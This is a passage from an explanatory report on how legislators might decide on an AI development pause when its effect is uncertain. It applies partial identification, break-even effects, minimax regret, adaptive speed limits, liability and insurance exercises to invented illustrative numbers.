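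Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule on the specialist backfires whenever the two companies share revenue. But the result depends on customers paying for safety. If they did not, the creator in this simple version would add no safety even without a law, so a rule on the specialist could not lower the creator's contribution.

### Which observations would test these results?

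Each result depends on something that researchers or governments could check, at least in part:

| Result | What it assumes | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| A leader's 12-month pause lowers global risk by 51 points | The first country to finish ends the danger from the other | Whether one developer's AI can defend against attacks by another's in realistic exercises |
| An agreement lasts about 19 months | How much governments value control of AI, and what inspections cost | Trial inspections of data centres with planted violations, and what each government will accept in return for them |
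| Firms can sustain pacing at moderate hazards | Profits matter more than distant gains from a lead, and firms expect rivals to respond | Whether competitors slow down when one firm does, and speed up when it resumes |
| A weak rule on specialists lowers safety | Customers pay for safety, and creators leave more of the work to specialists | Safety tests of general-purpose models before and after such a rule |

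Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks is a small test of how rivals respond. Researchers could compare competitors' training schedules before and after the announcement. But if competitors also delayed, they might have been responding to the same political pressure as Anthropic. If they didn't, the delay might have been too short to change plans they had already made.

Negotiations could reveal more about governments' payoffs. Gan's model counts only the resources that inspections use, but a government may also fear that inspectors will learn its secrets. If a third country offered to pay for the inspections and both governments still refused, money would probably not be the main obstacle, and cheaper inspections would prolong an agreement less than they do in Gan's model.

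## How can legislators choose when the effect stays uncertain?

Experiments, inspections and negotiations could narrow the range of possible effects, but legislators will probably have to vote on a pause while credible estimates still run from helpful to harmful. They face four kinds of uncertainty, which call for different responses:

- People may agree on how a pause works but not on a parameter, such as the productivity of safety research. Experiments can narrow this disagreement.
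- People may disagree about which model is right. In Gan's work on rivals, one assumption about how the danger ends changes the effect of a leader's pause from 51 points to 5. Averaging the two gives 28, which neither version of the model supports.
- A pause may have consequences that nobody has listed. Nobody can give these a probability, but a legislature can prefer laws that it can quickly amend or end.
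- People may agree on every effect and still disagree about values, such as how much delay in new medicines a safer world is worth. More data will not settle that.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises "incredible certitude", the habit of giving exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. Manski thinks researchers do this partly because the public and other scientists reward strong, simple findings. One variety is "dueling certitudes", in which two camps make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. Public argument about a pause often looks like this.

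The alternative is partial identification, which works out the range of answers that fit the data and some credible assumptions. Suppose half of all states have an AI safety law, and serious incidents occur in 30 per cent of the states with the law and 40 per cent of those without it. The rate is 10 points lower in the states with the law, but nobody has observed what the rate in the other states would be if they had it too. Without further assumptions, it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the overall rate if every state had the law would be between 15 and 65 per cent. By the same reasoning, the overall rate if no state had the law would be between 20 and 70 per cent. The effect of the law therefore lies between a 55-point fall and a 45-point rise.

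A range found this way always includes zero, so we can never tell from the data alone whether a law helps. If we also assume that the law never causes an incident, the range shrinks to between a 55-point fall and no effect. Anyone who rejects that assumption can still use the wider range. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

There are no past pauses to study, so we cannot use data to bound the risk under a pause. Any useful range has to come from theory and judgement.

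Legislators can combine ranges from several methods. Suppose three methods estimate the fall in risk at 1 to 10 points, −2 to 6 points and 4 to 12 points, where a negative fall is a rise. If all three ranges contain the true effect, it must lie where they overlap, between 4 and 6 points. If at least one range contains it but nobody knows which, the combined range is −2 to 12 points.

Climate scientists face a similar problem. Manski reports that several dozen groups run climate models and have no agreed way to pick the best. Climate scientists usually combine the results into a single projection, partly because they think policymakers want one. Manski and two colleagues instead kept several models and looked for a policy that would do tolerably well whichever model was right. Legislators could use models of a pause in the same way.

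A legislator only needs to know whether a law's effect is large enough to justify the law, so a range of estimates can be enough to guide a vote. Some ranges are too wide for this.

### The break-even effect

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a pause costs 20. The units could be money, years of life or anything else that puts both on one scale. The break-even effect, the smallest reduction in risk at which the pause is worth its cost, is

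20 ÷ 1,000 = 2 percentage points

If every credible estimate is above 2 points, the legislator can vote for the pause without deciding which estimate is right, and can likewise vote against it if they are all below 2 points. The expert panel's median forecast of the total risk by 2050 is only 2 per cent. If that forecast is right, the pause would have to remove all of the risk to break even.

The break-even effect also depends heavily on values. Someone who counts future generations might put the harm of a catastrophe at 10,000 units, which lowers the break-even effect to 0.2 points. Someone who puts it at 100 units would need the risk to fall by 20 points.

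The 20 units should cover only what a pause changes. *Financial costs of an AI pause* considers a two-year international pause starting in 2028 and notes that money leaving one industry moves to the next-best one. A fall in the share prices of AI companies would therefore overstate the loss to the whole economy. The total should also include slower productivity growth and delayed medical discoveries, but these are harder to estimate.

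### One choice under several rules

Now suppose credible estimates of the pause's effect run from a 2-point rise in risk to a 10-point fall. If risk rises by 2 points, that subtracts 20 units of value and the pause itself subtracts another 20, for a net value of −40. If risk falls by 10 points, that adds 100 units, for a net value of +80 after subtracting the same 20 for the pause. Rejecting the pause has a net value of 0 by definition.

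A legislator who gives the two ends equal weight gets an average of +20 and votes for the pause. The pause is better on average if the chance of the good end is above one in three, the point where the expected gain (80 × 1/3) equals the expected loss (40 × 2/3).

A legislator who judges each option by its worst result compares −40 with 0 and keeps the status quo. This rule is less simple than it looks, because it can depend on whether we measure changes or total losses. Suppose the pause helps most when the world is most dangerous:

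| | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause | Loss without a pause | Loss with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad end of the range | 5% | 7% | 50 | 90 |
| Good end of the range | 25% | 15% | 250 | 170 |

The effects are still a 2-point rise and a 10-point fall, but the largest total loss is now 250 without a pause and 170 with one. A legislator who applies the worst-case rule to total losses would therefore choose the pause.

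Minimax regret avoids this ambiguity. Regret is the gap between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved, an idea that *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) traces to a 1951 paper by Savage. Under this rule, legislators choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is 40 if they pause, which happens when the bad end is true, and 80 if they reject the pause, which happens when the good end is true. Legislators following the rule would therefore pause, as they would in the table above.

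With only two options, the minimax regret choice depends on the midpoint of the range, as *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) finds for a similar problem. The midpoint here is +20, so the rule favours the pause. If opponents persuaded the legislature that a pause might raise the risk by 7 points instead of 2, the bad end would fall to −90 and the rule would favour the status quo. Because an unlikely scenario at either end can change the answer, somebody independent should decide which scenarios are credible enough to include.

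Manski prefers minimax regret to the common practice of keeping the status quo unless a statistical test rejects "no effect". Such tests usually allow a 5 per cent chance of wrongly adopting a useless treatment and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of missing a useful one, regardless of how much harm each mistake would do. In the example, wrongly rejecting the pause can do up to twice as much harm as wrongly adopting it, so the rule should be stricter about wrongly rejecting it, but the usual test is stricter about wrongly adopting it.

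### Why nobody can pause two thirds of the world

Minimax regret does better still when a decision maker can treat only some people. Suppose a health service is choosing a drug for many similar patients, and the drug's value per patient could be anywhere from −40 to +80. If the service treats a share s of them, its regret per patient is 40s if the value is −40 and 80(1 − s) if the value is +80. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which happens when s is two thirds. The largest possible regret is then about 27, compared with 40 if the service treats everyone and 80 if it treats no one.

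A worldwide pause cannot be divided like this, because there is only one world to treat. Stopping two thirds of developers would not achieve two thirds of the effect, because the remaining third could still cause a global catastrophe.

A legislature could instead draw lots and pause with a probability of two thirds. This also gives an average regret of 27, but the actual regret would be 40 or 80 if the draw went the wrong way. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) points out that ethics or legislation may rule out such random choices even when they minimise the largest regret.

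Legislators can use partial measures instead, but each one needs its own estimate. Suppose a pacing rule costs 6 units and its effect on risk ranges from a half-point increase to a 5-point decrease. Suppose also that a conditional pause ends after three months unless rivals join, which limits the loss to 10 units at the bad end of its range and keeps the full benefit at the good end.

| Option | Value at the bad end | Value at the good end | Average | Largest regret, without the conditional pause | Largest regret, with it |
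|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Pacing rule | −11 | +44 | +16.5 | 36 | 36 |
| Full pause | −40 | +80 | +20 | 40 | 40 |
| Conditional pause | −10 | +80 | +35 | – | 10 |

Equal weighting and minimax regret both select the conditional pause if it is available. If it is not, equal weighting selects the full pause and minimax regret selects the pacing rule.

The advantage of this conditional pause depends on being able to tell within three months whether it is working. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version for a single company, which would move staff to alignment and products during the pause and resume training if others did not follow. Irving also warns that a conditional pause is not simply easier to obtain than an ordinary one, because the company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies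 don't usually do. A legislature would have the same trouble, particularly if a rival announced a pause that nobody could inspect.

### Is better evidence worth the wait?

The value of information is how much evidence improves a decision on average. Suppose the two ends of the range are equally likely, and legislators could learn from a study which is true before choosing between a full pause and the status quo. They would pause only if the good end were true, so their decision would be worth 40 units on average. Voting for the pause today would be worth 20 on average, so the study is worth at most 20 units.

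| Chance that the study points to the right end | Average value of deciding after the study | Gain over voting now |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 20 | 0 |
| 80% | 28 | 8 |
| 100% | 40 | 20 |

Evidence has value only if it could change the vote, and the study that is right 65 per cent of the time could not. Even after a discouraging result, the good end would still have a 35 per cent chance. That is above the one-in-three threshold, so legislators would pause anyway.

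These figures assume that a later pause would work as well as one now. It will achieve less if safety research does less good a year from now, or if the rival has more chips by then. Even with a perfect study, waiting is worthwhile only if the delayed pause would still lower the risk by more than 6 points at the good end, compared with 10 for a pause now. With the study that is right 80 per cent of the time, the delayed pause would have to lower the risk by more than 8 points.

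The result of a study of something other than a pause, such as a trial of waiting periods, may not fully apply to a pause. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of decision theory for policy, describes what minimax regret implies in such cases. If the possible mismatch is small compared with the study's margin of error, the decision maker should act as if the result applied fully. If the mismatch could be larger, the decision maker should randomise the choice, which gives the study less influence. If it could be severe enough, the decision maker should ignore the study.

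Many people who support a pause in principle want to wait for other reasons. According to Grace's *AI pause the case for ASAP*, some think current models aren't dangerous yet and that more advanced AI would help with safety research during the pause. They may also fear that the public will tolerate only a few months of pausing in total, or will turn against AI safety if an early pause seems unnecessary in hindsight. Grace finds these arguments questionable. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) argues that waiting for human-level AI would make a pause harder to achieve. Gan's result that agreements become harder to enforce as chips accumulate somewhat supports this view.

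### Could AI development restart after a pause?

Whether to pause first and study later depends on how easily a legislature could undo a pause. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that a halt would last extremely long, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace also thinks the harm from stopping AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from failing to stop dangerous AI.

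wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever*, have, takes the opposite view. AI progress in the short run depends on investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would probably break that momentum and cause an AI winter, a long period in which funding dries up. Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of computer chips. The post also makes a value judgement, that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

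In the example, even a small chance that the full pause becomes permanent can eliminate its average benefit. Suppose a permanent halt would do 400 units of harm, after allowing for any catastrophes it prevented. A 5 per cent chance of that outcome reduces the full pause's average benefit by 20 units, to zero. The conditional pause would still be worth 15 units.

The fear has some historical support. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany declared a three-month moratorium affecting its nuclear plants and later phased out nuclear power. But Germany could buy energy from other sources, whereas a country that stopped AI development while its rivals continued would face strong pressure to restart.

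The investment argument also conflicts with another common objection to a pause, that a burst of progress would follow it. That danger arises if companies keep buying chips during the pause, which means investment has not collapsed. If investment does collapse, there will be fewer new chips and the burst will be weaker. A legislator can worry about both possibilities, but should not add up both harms in the same scenario.

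The length and exit terms of a pause probably matter more than whether it is called a pause. Investors can plan around a three-month pause with a fixed end date much more easily than around one that lasts until a regulator is satisfied. An automatic end date makes a pause less likely to become permanent, but it would also end a pause that was working unless the legislature voted to renew it.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

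The decision rules so far help legislators choose between options that someone has already designed. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how to design a regulation when the regulator knows less than the company. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody is sure which. A company can scale it up but cannot scale it back down. People learn about the technology by scaling it up and by waiting, which may reveal slow side effects. Either society bears more of the harm than the company does, or the company captures more of the gain.

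Suppose an AI system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. At full scale, it brings society 10 units of benefit a year if it is safe and 50 units of harm a year if it is dangerous. After a year, everyone will know whether it is safe.

- Full scale now, for two years: 2 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50) = 8
- Wait a year, then use it only if it is safe: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting is slightly better for society. But a company that bears only a fifth of the harm expects a payoff of 16 from going to full scale now and 9 from waiting, so it will rush.

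Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit fixes this by capping the technology's scale at each date. The regulator works out what scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, then sets the cap at that scale. The cap changes as evidence arrives. In this example, it would be zero in the first year, then full scale if the system proved safe. The company may go more slowly, and it pays no tax or penalty for anything below the cap.

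The paper proves that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee. If the company has no private information, the regulator cannot do better than its own best path. If the company knows more and stays below the cap, society is no worse off, because a company that cares less about harm than society does would hold back only for reasons that society shares. Among the rules with this guarantee, this one is also the only one that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later, provided the set of possible technology levels is finite.

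"Worst case" here covers everything the company might privately learn and a wide class of company preferences. It does not cover the worst thing that AI might do, because the guarantee concerns society's average outcome and the system may still prove dangerous. The guarantee also requires the regulator and company to start with the same beliefs, which is a serious limitation given how far experts' estimates of AI risk diverge. Even a small difference can change the result. In the invented case, if the chance of safety were 92 per cent instead of 90, going to full scale immediately would be the better choice, and the speed limit would allow it. The model also has only one company, so a cap cannot push development towards a rival, and it assumes that nobody breaks the cap.

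Their companion paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, explains why a hard limit can be safer than a tax. A company may suffer from "weak optimism", growing more confident with every quiet month but not confident enough to justify going on. Suppose a system has a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a visible accident each time the company expands it. After three expansions without an accident, the chance of danger is down to

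0.4 × 0.8³ ÷ (0.4 × 0.8³ + 0.6) ≈ 25 per cent

With the payoffs above, a company that considers only the next year's gain would expand at any figure below 50 per cent, whereas society would want it to expand only below 17 per cent. A tax could close this gap only if the regulator knew what the company believed. A hard limit works without that knowledge, though it will sometimes hold back a system that the company correctly believes is safe.

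A pause is a temporary speed limit of zero, and the model supports one only if the regulator itself would choose that speed. It supports an adjustable rule more strongly than a fixed ban. The result also holds if waiting gives people time to reduce the harms, for instance through safety research.

### Testing, liability and the price of a disaster

Legislators can also let companies proceed but make them pay for any damage they cause. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which sets up conflicts over who pays.

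Guerreiro and colleagues show why liability alone is not enough. Suppose a system is worth 10 to its users. Society expects it to do 15 units of damage to others, while the developer expects 5. A developer who must pay for all the damage still expects to gain 5, so it releases the system. Liability therefore depends on the accuracy of the developer's forecast. A tax set in advance can correct the final decision to release, but may encourage too much testing on the public beforehand. Their best policy therefore lets the regulator decide both the size of the test and whether to release the system.

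Testing and liability can still complement each other. A test before release guards against an overoptimistic developer, and liability gives the developer a reason to fix problems that appear afterwards. That incentive weakens as the possible damage grows, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer with $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage pays at most a tenth of it. Insurance may not cover the rest. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that insurers may lack the capacity to cover large-scale harm from AI (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to help a robust insurance market develop.

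Insurers normally set prices from past losses. For AI catastrophes, Carpenter and two co-authors propose adapting the US government's terrorism exercise instead. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate how much they would lose. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. All but the smallest relevant insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 per cent respond. In one estimate, losses from an attack on nuclear power plants were more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

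An AI version would help estimate the cost of a catastrophe, which is half of the break-even calculation. If a scenario would cost $240 billion and a security rule costs $1 billion, the rule has to lower the scenario's probability by about 0.4 percentage points to pay for itself. The exercise would not estimate that probability or the rule's effect on it. The Treasury could get closer to estimating the effect by asking insurers to price the same scenario with and without a proposed safeguard, such as a faster shutdown procedure.

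Carpenter and co-authors accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, which would make it much harder to price than a single terrorist attack. They reply that nobody can know whether the method works until insurers try it, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in autumn 2001. Insured losses would leave out much of the harm in the most extreme cases, because insurers could not pay claims after human extinction.

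### Why a policy's score is not its effect

Two instruments published in 2026 give AI policies scores, which a busy legislator could easily mistake for estimates of how well the policies work.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, measure how strongly a proposal emphasises each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They developed the scoring criteria from expert interviews and computer analysis of policy texts. A legislator can use the scores to see, for example, whether a bill focuses more on export controls or consumer protection. They say that they assess a proposal's relevance to these goals, not its effectiveness. They also found that commercial language models tend to understate the differences that their instrument shows.

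In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare the policies of seven countries and the European Union. They assess each government's laws, strategies and guidance together, and tie every score to a particular provision. Their criteria include whether the policies address serious risks and whether the responsible institutions can carry them out. They too state that they assess what policies provide on paper and do not estimate enforcement or outcomes.

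A score describes the treatment and doesn't measure its effect, which is the difference between two potential outcomes. A law that requires safety tests might score highly but change nothing in a country where every developer already runs them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak safety rule for specialists makes the final product less safe, but a scorer reading the text would still record more attention to safety. A pause would get the same score whether or not a rival was about to overtake the country that adopted it.

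A researcher cannot estimate the effects of laws by checking whether countries with high scores have fewer incidents, because the comparison would be confounded. The scoring instruments are more useful before anyone estimates an effect, when drafters can use them to find and fix gaps in a bill, such as the lack of a named enforcer or the omission of contractors or internal use.

### A one-page briefing

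A legislator's briefing should let readers find the point on which they disagree. This version uses the invented numbers above and the 12-month American pause defined earlier:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Pass or reject a 12-month pause on capability research by the largest developers in the United States |
| Estimand | The probability that humans irreversibly lose control of AI by 1 March 2037 if someone imposed the pause, minus the probability if someone imposed its rejection |
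| Range without strong assumptions | The data alone rule out nothing |
| Range with the main assumptions | From a 2-point rise to a 10-point fall, if developers obey, safety research continues and China may or may not pause |
| Range with one more assumption | A fall of 2 to 10 points, if China also pauses within three months |
| Break-even effect | A fall of 2 points if a catastrophe is 50 times as bad as the cost of the pause; 0.2 points if it is 500 times as bad |
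| Result under each rule | Equal weighting: pause. Worst change from the status quo: reject. Minimax regret: pause |
| Source of the range | Which parts come from data, models and expert judgement, and who chose the two ends |
| Left out | A pause that becomes permanent; political backlash; consequences that nobody has listed |
| Evidence that could change the vote | Whether China accepts inspections; whether safety methods still work on stronger models |
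| Exit | The date or finding that ends the pause, and who decides |

In this example, a legislator who is confident that China would follow can support the pause, because even the smallest fall in the range equals the break-even effect. A legislator who doubts this has to choose a decision rule. The two can therefore debate whether China would follow instead of whether AI is dangerous.

The same page should have a column for every serious alternative, including a pacing rule and a conditional pause. Whoever prepares it should publish the assumptions before the range, so that nobody can extend one end of the range after seeing which vote it supports.
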